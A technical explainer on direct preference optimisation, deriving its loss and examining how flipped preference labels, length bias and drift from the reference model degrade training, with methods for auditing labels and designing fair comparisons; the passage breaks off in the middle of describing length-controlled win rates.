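# Robust direct preference optimisation under noisy preference labels and length bias

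## How direct preference optimisation works and where it goes wrong

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a human or machine annotator has labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This change is measured against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training.

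*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model, which scores answers, to the preference pairs, then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function on a fixed dataset, and in the original experiments this did not reduce quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, at its best setting. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, recalls that the paper appeared while many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO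 work. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, now call it a standard objective for offline alignment, which uses existing data.

Models trained with DPO often fail in three ways. Wrong labels push them towards the worse answer, their answers grow much longer than those in the data, and they drift towards answers the data never covered. All three problems stem from the form of the loss, so the derivation comes first.

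### From preference pairs to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, describes how annotators choose. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator choosing y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The derivation relies on the fact that the probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

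In RLHF, developers fit a reward model by making the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over the dataset. They then look for the language model π that maximises

average reward of π's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt,

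KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. In words, it is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, taken over the answers that π itself writes. It is zero when the models are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the language model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The reference strength β sets the price of moving away.

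### Deriving the loss

This maximisation has an exact solution. Both terms of the objective are averages over π's answers, so they fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the expression folds into a single log-ratio, with π(y | x) on top and π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) underneath. The lower part is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with reward. It would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1, which in general it does not. Dividing by its sum repairs that:

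q(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, the best model is q.

Knowing this formula does not yet help anyone to train a model. Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, and even an estimate of it is expensive. The way round is to read the formula backwards, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

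r(x, y) = β · log( q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the term β · log Z(x), and it cancels.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β be 1. The reweighted values are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, so Z is 2.79 and the best model's probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The log-ratio of the third answer is log(0.53/0.2), about 0.97, and that of the second is about −0.03. Both are lower than the true rewards by log Z, about 1.03, so log Z cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving the true reward gap of 1.

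What remains is to put the model in training, π, in the place of the unknown best model q and to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair the DPO loss is

For each preference pair, direct preference optimisation minimises the loss −log σ(m), with m = β · log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β · log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ). Here x is the prompt, π is the model being trained, π_ref is the fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant.

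Rafailov and colleagues prove that this log-ratio form can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can describe, if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best model. Each group of these equivalent functions contains exactly one that can be written as a log-ratio, so the language model also serves as its own reward model.

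### Implicit reward, margin and gradient weight

Three quantities from this loss recur in every later correction. The implicit reward of an answer is β times the log of the trained model's probability for it divided by the reference model's. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The gradient weight measures how hard a single pair pushes the model, and it comes from differentiating the loss:

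gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ].

The bracketed term gives the direction of the training step, which raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight, which Lambert describes as "how wrong" the model is about the pair.

The example below uses one preference pair partway through training, with β = 0.1, the default in the original paper. The log-probabilities are invented, but their size is plausible for answers of a few dozen tokens.

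| Answer | Log-probability, trained model | Log-probability, reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −45 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Rejected | −41 | −39 | −2 | −0.2 |

The margin is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5), about 0.38. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model were identical, so every pair in the dataset had a margin of 0, a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. Training has since moved this pair's margin in the direction of its label, which has somewhat reduced its gradient weight.

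The trained model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, with a log-probability of −41 against −42 for the chosen answer. A positive margin means only that the model has shifted towards the chosen answer since training began. With β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-ratios give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.08. A larger β therefore makes the pair's weight fall towards zero after a smaller shift in the model's probabilities.

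The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If they were −5 and −15 instead of 3 and −2, the margin would be 1.0 and the loss would be lower, at 0.31, even though the chosen answer would be about 150 times less probable than at the start. Lambert shows a milder form of this in a real run with a one-billion-parameter model, where the margin widens while the chosen answers' log-probability drifts down.

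### Wrong labels

When the labels are right, the gradient weight helps by reducing the influence of pairs the model already orders correctly and focusing training on those it gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the loss without the weight can make the language model degenerate. The weight becomes a problem when a pair is flipped, meaning that its label is the reverse of the true preference. The flip rate, ε, is the share of such pairs in a dataset. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite reports of more than 25% noise in one popular dataset.

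When a pair's label is flipped, the DPO gradient has the wrong sign. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) notes that the gradients then "increase likelihood of dis-preferred answers". This update also gets larger if the model learns the true preference from the correctly labelled pairs around the flipped one. The model begins to give the better answer the higher implicit reward, but that answer is labelled as rejected, so the margin turns negative and the weight on the gradient increases.

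| Margin m | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A flipped pair at m = −3 has a weight of about 0.95, while a correct pair that the model orders just as firmly, at m = 3, has a weight of about 0.05. The ratio is e³, so one flipped pair has about as much weight as twenty such correct pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weighting aggressive and warns that it can amplify the noise.

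Suppose everyone agrees about the better answer in many comparable pairs, but a share ε of the labels is flipped. If M is the model's margin in favour of the better answer, the correct labels raise it with total weight (1 − ε) · σ(−M), and the flipped labels lower it with total weight ε · σ(M). Training stalls when the two weights are equal, at M = log((1 − ε)/ε). With 20% of labels flipped, M stalls at 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for the better answer even though the true preference is unanimous.

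Liang and colleagues prove that, in general, if P is the true probability that annotators prefer an answer and ε is the rate at which labels are flipped, the optimum of the DPO loss on noisy labels is P + (1 − 2P) · ε. At a flip rate of 20%, a true preference of 90% becomes 74%, and the margin drops from 2.2 to about 1.05. The distortion is largest for the clearest preferences and is zero for ties.

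As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the distorted preference stays on the same side of 50% as the true one, so with unlimited data DPO would still rank the answers correctly. Im and Li reach a similar conclusion for finite data and a limited number of training steps. When the data separate good answers from bad ones clearly and there are enough pairs, the share of new pairs that the model misorders stays near zero over a wide range of flip rates. The number of pairs needed grows sharply when the separation is poor or the flip rate is high.

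The problem is hard to fix because a margin of −3 can mean either that the label is wrong or that the label is right but the pair is difficult. A difficult pair with a correct label should get a heavy weight, but the loss for that one pair is the same in both cases.

### Longer answers

DPO also lengthens answers far more than the length bias in its training labels would suggest. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found only a slight bias towards longer answers in two standard datasets. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in a set of assistant dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. The models they trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. On the dialogues, this happened within the first tenth of one pass through the data. The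 process that lengthens the answers involves answers outside the training data.

### Drift from the reference model

The loss contains the probabilities of only two answers per prompt and does not directly constrain the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by splitting its probability evenly between them, but also by giving almost all of it to C, which no annotator saw. In real training the result is overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. With models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on the summarisation task, the runs that were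 only weakly tied to the reference model did best after about a quarter of the data. After that, their win rates fell while the KL divergence kept growing. The β in the loss evidently does not prevent this on its own.

### Separate causes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, note that most earlier work tackles only one of the three failures. Their method corrects each one separately, with its own setting: a noise term for suspect labels, a penalty on length, and a term that discourages answers outside the data. The experiments suggest that no single correction fixes all three failures.

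DPO can drift away from its training data even when the labels are clean. In a toy experiment, Rafailov and colleagues in 2024 trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, so the data contained no contradictory or wrong labels. DPO and two related methods still moved a substantial amount of probability onto sequences that were not in the data, while both sequences in the pair became less probable. A length penalty did not stop the drift either. The same study added one to a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and quality still peaked and then fell as the KL divergence grew, possibly more steeply than without the penalty.

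Holding the model closer to the reference with a larger β does shorten its answers, since Park and colleagues found the longest ones at the smallest β. But a length penalty shortens them with less loss of quality. Runs with a small β and a length penalty produced answers as short as runs with a large β and no penalty, yet won more comparisons, by close to 20% on the dialogues. They also moved further from the reference model, which suggests that distance from the reference and answer length are only loosely related. Neither a length penalty nor a larger β corrects flipped pairs, in which the worse answer is labelled as chosen.

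The causes are separate, but they can make each other worse. The three-answer example needed two contradictory labels, and flipped labels are an obvious source of such contradictions. A noisy dataset may therefore allow the model to drift more than a clean one of the same size.

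## Auditing the labels for errors and for a preference for length

Developers can measure flipped labels and length bias in a dataset before they change the loss. Some corrections need the flip rate as an input, and most assume a particular kind of error. An audit therefore has to estimate how many labels are wrong and why.

### Kinds of wrong label

Random flips, such as misclicks, reverse each label with the same probability ε, whatever the two answers contain. Most theory on noisy preferences assumes such flips, including Liang and colleagues' proof of how noise distorts DPO's optimum.

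Annotators tend to make mistakes on pairs whose answers are close in quality. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models this by assuming that annotators choose the worse answer with probability 1 − σ(k · gap), where the gap is the difference in true reward and k measures how sharply annotators perceive it. With k = 1, annotators err on 5% of pairs with a gap of 3 and on 38% of pairs with a gap of 0.5. With enough data, these errors don't bias DPO, because at k = 1 the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When k is below 1, the learned margins are too small.

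Label flips can also depend on something other than quality. If hurried annotators pick the longer answer, their mistakes all push the model toward longer answers, and more data will not average them out.

When two answers are equally good, neither is the right choice, and an annotator whose form has no "tie" option has to invent a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use the survey-research term "non-attitude" for a response with no preference behind it, such as a rating of a routine greeting. Random choices on tied pairs cancel out over a large dataset, but if annotators tend to choose the longer answer, those pairs train the model to write longer answers.

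Finally, the errors may come from particular annotators. *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each annotator a reliability, the probability that their label matches the collective preference. Someone who clicks at random has a reliability of 0.5 on two-way choices, and a malicious annotator who always picks the worse answer has a reliability of 0. The malicious annotator is less of a problem once identified, because reversing their labels makes them all correct. Finding such people requires a record of who labelled what. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release each annotator's preferences separately, and notes that most of them disclose little about who their annotators are.

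### Disagreement as a difference of taste

Calling a minority label wrong assumes that the pair has one right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the sources of disagreement in two preference datasets into ten categories and concludes that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreements by cause. Inattention and unclear guidelines produce noise that better procedures can remove, while differences in belief and experience produce disagreements worth recording.

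Annotators may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some evidence that the question affects how often annotators agree. Crowdworkers agreed on 61.7% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.0% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone.

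Cao and colleagues reply that, for an algorithm that learns a single preference, legitimate disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise". This is correct for the gradient, because a dissenting label pushes the model the other way whatever the dissenter's reasons. But the reasons matter when a developer tries to correct the noise. Suppose annotators really split 60 to 40 over two styles. Plain DPO would learn a 60% preference. A developer who wrongly assumed that 25% of the labels were flips, and corrected for them, would get 70%, and one who assumed 40% would get 100%, turning a modest majority into a consensus. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a related problem, that pooling labels can collapse several acceptable answers into one target.

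How much of the disagreement comes from taste probably depends on how definite a standard the task sets. Summaries have a fairly definite one, unlike advice on a controversial subject. In the summarisation project behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the Reddit TL;DR preference data, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Discussing the comparisons raised agreement to about 95%. Some of that rise may be politeness, but discussion would not so easily remove fixed differences of taste.

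### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Papers on robust DPO often open with the claim that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. Liang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both cite Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, for this claim. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. They took their figures from earlier papers, few of which had a ground truth to compare with.

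Gao and colleagues took their figure for human labels, 19–37%, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In that study, two humans agreed on 81% of pairs excluding ties and 63% including them. Gao and colleagues subtracted both numbers from 100 and attributed the result to crowd workers, but the study's 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, whom it classed as experts.

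Several of the figures for AI labels come from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well a language model can stand in for human annotators. Some of the reward-model figures come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name.

| Figure quoted as noise | What the source measured |
|---|---|
| 19–37%, human labels | Disagreement between two people, without and with ties |
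| 15–34%, AI labels | Disagreement between GPT-4 and one person, without and with ties |
| 22%, 27.9% and 30.9%, AI labels | Disagreement between Google's PaLM 2 and one human label, on summaries, harmlessness and helpfulness |
| 35.5–36.8%, reward models | Errors of Meta's reward models in predicting held-out human labels |

Two people disagree more often than either of them errs. If each errs independently with probability e on pairs that have one right answer, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 19% therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. This formula does not apply to the 37% figure, which also counts cases where one person chose an answer and the other called a tie.

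The AI figures have a similar problem, because a mismatch between a model and one human label may be the human's mistake. Lee and colleagues note that PaLM 2's 78% agreement with human labels on summaries is about as high as the 73–77% agreement among human annotators. The reward-model figures partly reflect how hard the pairs are, since *Llama 2* reports that accuracy falls steadily as the two answers become more similar.

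Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. If both favour longer answers, they will agree on the longer one even when it is worse. So 20–40% is a fair summary of how often labellers disagree, but we can infer little from it about the flip rate of any particular dataset, which could be well below that range or inside it.

### How the win rate falls as noise rises

Gao and colleagues also ran the experiment that later papers cite for the harm noisy labels do. They needed labels with a known error rate, so they used an 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the "gold" standard. T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold model, corrupted a set share of the labels, from 5% to 50%, and trained T5-Large on the result with DPO at β = 0.5. The win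 rate was the share of new prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

They corrupted the labels in three ways: random flips, flips that were more likely on close pairs, and flips caused by adding random errors to the gold scores. At the same flip rate, all three did similar harm. Below 30% noise, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% at a flip rate of 45%, and fell below 50% only when the labels were completely random.

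The abstract's claim that a ten-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points therefore applies only to the far end of the curve. Liang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both repeat the claim without that condition. The setting was also favourable, because the same gold model produced the labels and scored the results, and there were no ties or differences in taste.

Liang and colleagues ran a more realistic test on two language models with 7 billion parameters. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three existing datasets at random and used GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's win rates (%) were:

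| Training data | Model | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (dialogue) | Mistral-7B | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| UltraFeedback (dialogue) | Llama-2-7B | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca Comparison (dialogue) | Mistral-7B | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| Alpaca Comparison (dialogue) | Llama-2-7B | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
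| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered performance by only 4 to 8 points on the dialogue datasets, but by 13 and 22 points on the summaries. These flips added to any errors already in the datasets. If 17% of labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 40% at random would bring the total to about 43%, well into the steep part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found. That might explain the large drops on the summaries but not the small ones on dialogue, so the flip rate alone evidently doesn't predict how much performance will fall.

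The same experiments show why it helps to know which kind of flip the labels contain. When Gao and colleagues discarded pairs whose two responses the gold model scored similarly, the win rate improved under both kinds of pair-dependent noise. Discarding them did not help against random flips, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. Raising β or the dropout rate, two standard defences against overfitting, generally did not help.

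### Estimating the flip rate

A single label can't reveal whether it was flipped, so an audit estimates error rates over groups of pairs. The simplest check is to have several people label the same pairs. In the summarisation project, most comparisons had one label, but each labeller took 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 17% by the formula above. Where three labels were available, taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, erred independently on 17% of pairs, the majority would agree with the researchers 78% of the time. The errors in this dataset therefore look mostly independent, and voting can reduce errors of that kind.

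Agreement in other projects varies with the task and the form of the question:

- In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group hired without a screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.
- *HREF* (2024) collected four labels per pair on instruction-following tasks and reports 67.0% agreement when it compares each annotator with the rest.
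- For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed on 70% of pairs about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness.
- *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, gave three annotators a choice of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples, two agreed on 53%, and on 8% each chose differently. That works out at 57% agreement for an average pair of annotators, where guessing would give 25%.

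Showing some pairs to the same person twice, with the order of the answers swapped, helps to distinguish noise from differences in taste. Someone who contradicts their own earlier label probably had no firm preference, whereas two people who disagree but label consistently may want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in their data. However, people may have firm opinions less often when rating harm than when choosing between a good and a bad summary. Repeating pairs also won't identify annotators who consistently misread the question.

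The next check compares the dataset with a small subset that experts have labelled with care. If the experts are always right, the share of mismatches is the flip rate. With 200 pairs and a true flip rate of 25%, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, and with 1,000 pairs about 3. If the experts themselves err independently on a share t of pairs, and mismatches make up a share d, then

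ε = (d − t) / (1 − 2t).

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the Anthropic HH dialogue data, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. This implies a flip rate of 37% if the researchers made no errors, or 30% if they erred on 17% of pairs. The crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved, so neither rate applies to the whole dataset.

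The audited subset has to be a random sample. *RMB* checked its AI judges on a "golden set" of pairs on which all three annotators agreed, and the judges matched the human labels in 76% to 98% of cases, depending on the method and criterion. Unanimous pairs are easier than average, so an error rate measured on them would underestimate the rate in the full dataset.

Experts are too expensive for whole datasets, but an AI judge can label every pair. AI judges are now often more consistent than individual crowdworkers. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored 900 answers, with about five people scoring each answer. The agreement coefficient between OpenAI's o3 and the crowdworkers' average score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the typical worker, compared with the average of the others, it was 0.32.

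When the judge disagrees with a label, the pair needs review, but the label may still be right. In the MT-Bench study, people were shown GPT-4's verdict whenever it differed from theirs. They found it reasonable in 75% of these cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. Judges can also be biased towards length. The same study padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, and two of its three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Those judges date from 2023, but a judge biased towards long answers will still confirm the labels that favour them. Running the judge on the trusted subset as well shows its error rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes related work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

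### Measuring the preference for length

A comparison of average lengths is the natural place to start. The small gaps between the means in HH and TL;DR are easier to judge beside the medians and standard deviations, which Park and colleagues also report, in tokens:

| Dataset | Answer | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Chosen | 79.6 | 57 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic HH | Rejected | 75.7 | 51 | 73.3 |
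| Reddit TL;DR | Chosen | 37.9 | 36 | 13.9 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Rejected | 35.2 | 34 | 13.4 |

The gap is larger in HH, at 3.9 tokens against 2.7 in TL;DR, but HH answers vary far more in length. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is about 0.05 in HH and 0.20 in TL;DR, so length predicts the label better in TL;DR. If the lengths of the two summaries were independent and normally distributed, the longer one would be preferred about 56% of the time.

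Averages ignore which answers were paired with each other. A logistic regression of the label on the length difference uses that information. For each pair, the analyst puts the two answers in random order and fits

P(first answer chosen) = σ( a + b · (length of first − length of second) ).

The constant a measures any habit of choosing the first answer, and b measures the preference for length. For example, if b is 0.4 per 100 tokens, an answer that is 100 tokens longer wins 60% of the time.

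A positive b alone is not evidence of bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. Adding a measure of quality to the regression shows how much of b remains after accounting for quality. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Preferred, Not Safer*, using 5,168 comparisons of medical answers by clinicians, who had also scored each answer for accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers entered each pair a second time in reverse order, which forces a to zero. The copies add no information, so standard errors should still reflect the original number of pairs. The preferred answers were systematically longer. The researchers compared explanations using a pseudo-R², which is 0 when a model predicts no better than chance and 1 when it predicts every label with certainty. A model using accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.55, while one using length, clarity and completeness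 reached 0.59.

This result is weaker evidence of length bias than it appears, because the regression does not separate length from clarity and completeness, which are real virtues in a medical answer. All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups of features largely explain the same choices. An audit for length bias should include length as a separate variable, alongside quality scores from the trusted subset.

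### When both faults occur together

Random flips turn any true preference P into P + (1 − 2P) · ε, so they also hide part of the length preference. If ε = 0.25 and annotators prefer a clearly better answer with probability 0.9 and the longer of two equally good answers with probability 0.6, the recorded labels show these preferences with probabilities 0.7 and 0.55.

| Signal | True preference | Observed in the labels | After undoing the flips |
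|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The flips halve both signals' distance from 0.5, from 0.40 to 0.20 for quality and from 0.10 to 0.05 for length. Subtracting ε from the observed preference and dividing by 1 − 2ε undoes the flips and returns both distances to their original values. A developer who corrects only for flips therefore restores all of the preference for length. In this example, the regression coefficient b would double from about 0.2 to 0.4.

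The noise weakens the quality signal slightly more than the length signal when both are measured on the scale of DPO's margin, log(P / (1 − P)). The quality margin falls 61%, from 2.20 to 0.85, and the length margin falls 50%, from 0.41 to 0.20. Leaving the flips in place therefore makes length more important relative to quality in the trained model, even though both signals are weaker.

Flips that depend on length behave differently. Suppose annotators have no true preference for length and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, but careless annotators flip 35% of labels when the shorter answer is better and only 15% when the longer answer is better. The average flip rate is still 25%.

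| Pairs in which the better answer is | True preference for it | Flip rate | Observed | After undoing a 25% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Shorter | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The average observed preference for the better answer is 0.70, the same as with random flips, so the length bias can't be detected from the overall flip rate. But the longer answer wins 58% of comparisons, up from 50% without flips. Correcting for a uniform 25% flip rate increases this to 66% and gives one group an impossible preference of 106%. Correcting for each group's own flip rate restores the preference to 0.90 in both.

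The audit should therefore estimate the flip rate separately for pairs where the trusted label favours the longer answer and pairs where it favours the shorter one. With 200 trusted pairs in each group, flip rates of 15% and 35% would differ by almost five standard errors, so a few hundred trusted labels are enough to detect a problem of this size.

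## Setting up tests that separate quality from length and luck

A new training method can beat DPO in a test because its answers are better, because its answers are longer and the judge prefers long answers, or because one training run happened to turn out well. To rule out the last two explanations, developers have to finalize the test design before they see any results.

### What to fix before training

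Every method should start from the same reference model and train on the same pairs for the same number of steps. The test prompts, the judge, the number of training seeds and the rule for choosing a checkpoint should also be the same. The checkpoint rule matters because DPO's quality can peak partway through training, so a developer who picks the checkpoint that did best on the test prompts is partly selecting for luck. Trusted pairs from an audit help avoid this if the developer keeps them out of training and uses some to choose settings and others to measure the result.

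Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. *AdaDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, compares the two at the same 16 combinations of learning rate and β. The variant had the higher length-controlled win rate at 13 of them, but the higher raw win rate at only nine. Nine is close to half of 16, so a comparison of raw win rates at one hand-picked setting could have favoured either method.

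*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using the same code and five seeds for each. The best variant scored 4.1 points above DPO's 49.8%, with a p-value of 0.013. That meets the usual 5% threshold, but 19 independent comparisons at that threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. Li therefore required a p-value below 0.0026, and no variant was significantly better than DPO.

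The variants may still be useful despite this result. Li ran each one at its published default settings, and DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. A variant with the same spread would have needed a gain of about six points to pass.

Li also found that changing the seed often had no effect, because the software that shuffles the training data did not use it. In one set of runs, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. Anyone who reports results from several seeds should first check that the seeds produce different models.

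### The injected-flip test

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so experimenters add their own errors. They flip a known share of the training labels, train every method on the same corrupted pairs, and evaluate the models on data without added flips. Repeating this at several flip rates shows how much worse each method gets as more labels are flipped.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, with three seeds. A reward model compared each model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the flips did no harm. Plain DPO's win rate fell to 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and to 34.5% with 30% flipped.

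The methods in this test were not tuned quite equally. Luo and colleagues chose a setting for their method from three candidates, using one run at a flip rate of 20%, while the strongest competitor ran at its published settings. Two other methods used the true flip rate, which a developer would not know. A fairer design would give every method the same trusted pairs for tuning and a flip rate estimated from those pairs.

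In such a test, "clean" labels are just the original labels with no flips added. Two robust methods slightly beat DPO even on these, perhaps because the labels already contained errors.

The larger problem is that real labelling errors are not random. Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true preferences. With correct labels, the error in the model's learned direction was about 0.15. Random flips raised it to 0.38 for DPO. Flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference raised it to 0.59, and no correction they tried brought it below 0.56. A method that does well on random flips may therefore do little against systematic ones. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider the worst case, an attacker who chooses which labels to flip to steer the model. They note that earlier robust methods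 mainly address random noise or shifts in the data.

Experimenters can also add label flips that look more like real mistakes. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes flips more likely in close comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a logistic model of each pair's features to decide which training labels to reverse, then measures accuracy on a test set without added flips.

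For a dataset with suspected length bias, the flip rate should depend on length, as in the earlier example, where it is 15% when the longer answer is better and 35% when the shorter one is. A second run flips labels at random at the average rate, 25%, for comparison. If a method handles the random flips but not the length-dependent ones, it fails because the errors are systematic rather than because there are too many of them.

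### How the length-controlled win rate works

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, shows how much length can affect a win rate. For each instruction, a judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than a baseline model's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64%, while telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 23%.

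Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction x:

P(tested model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ_x ).

- θ measures how much better the tested model is than the baseline, apart from length.
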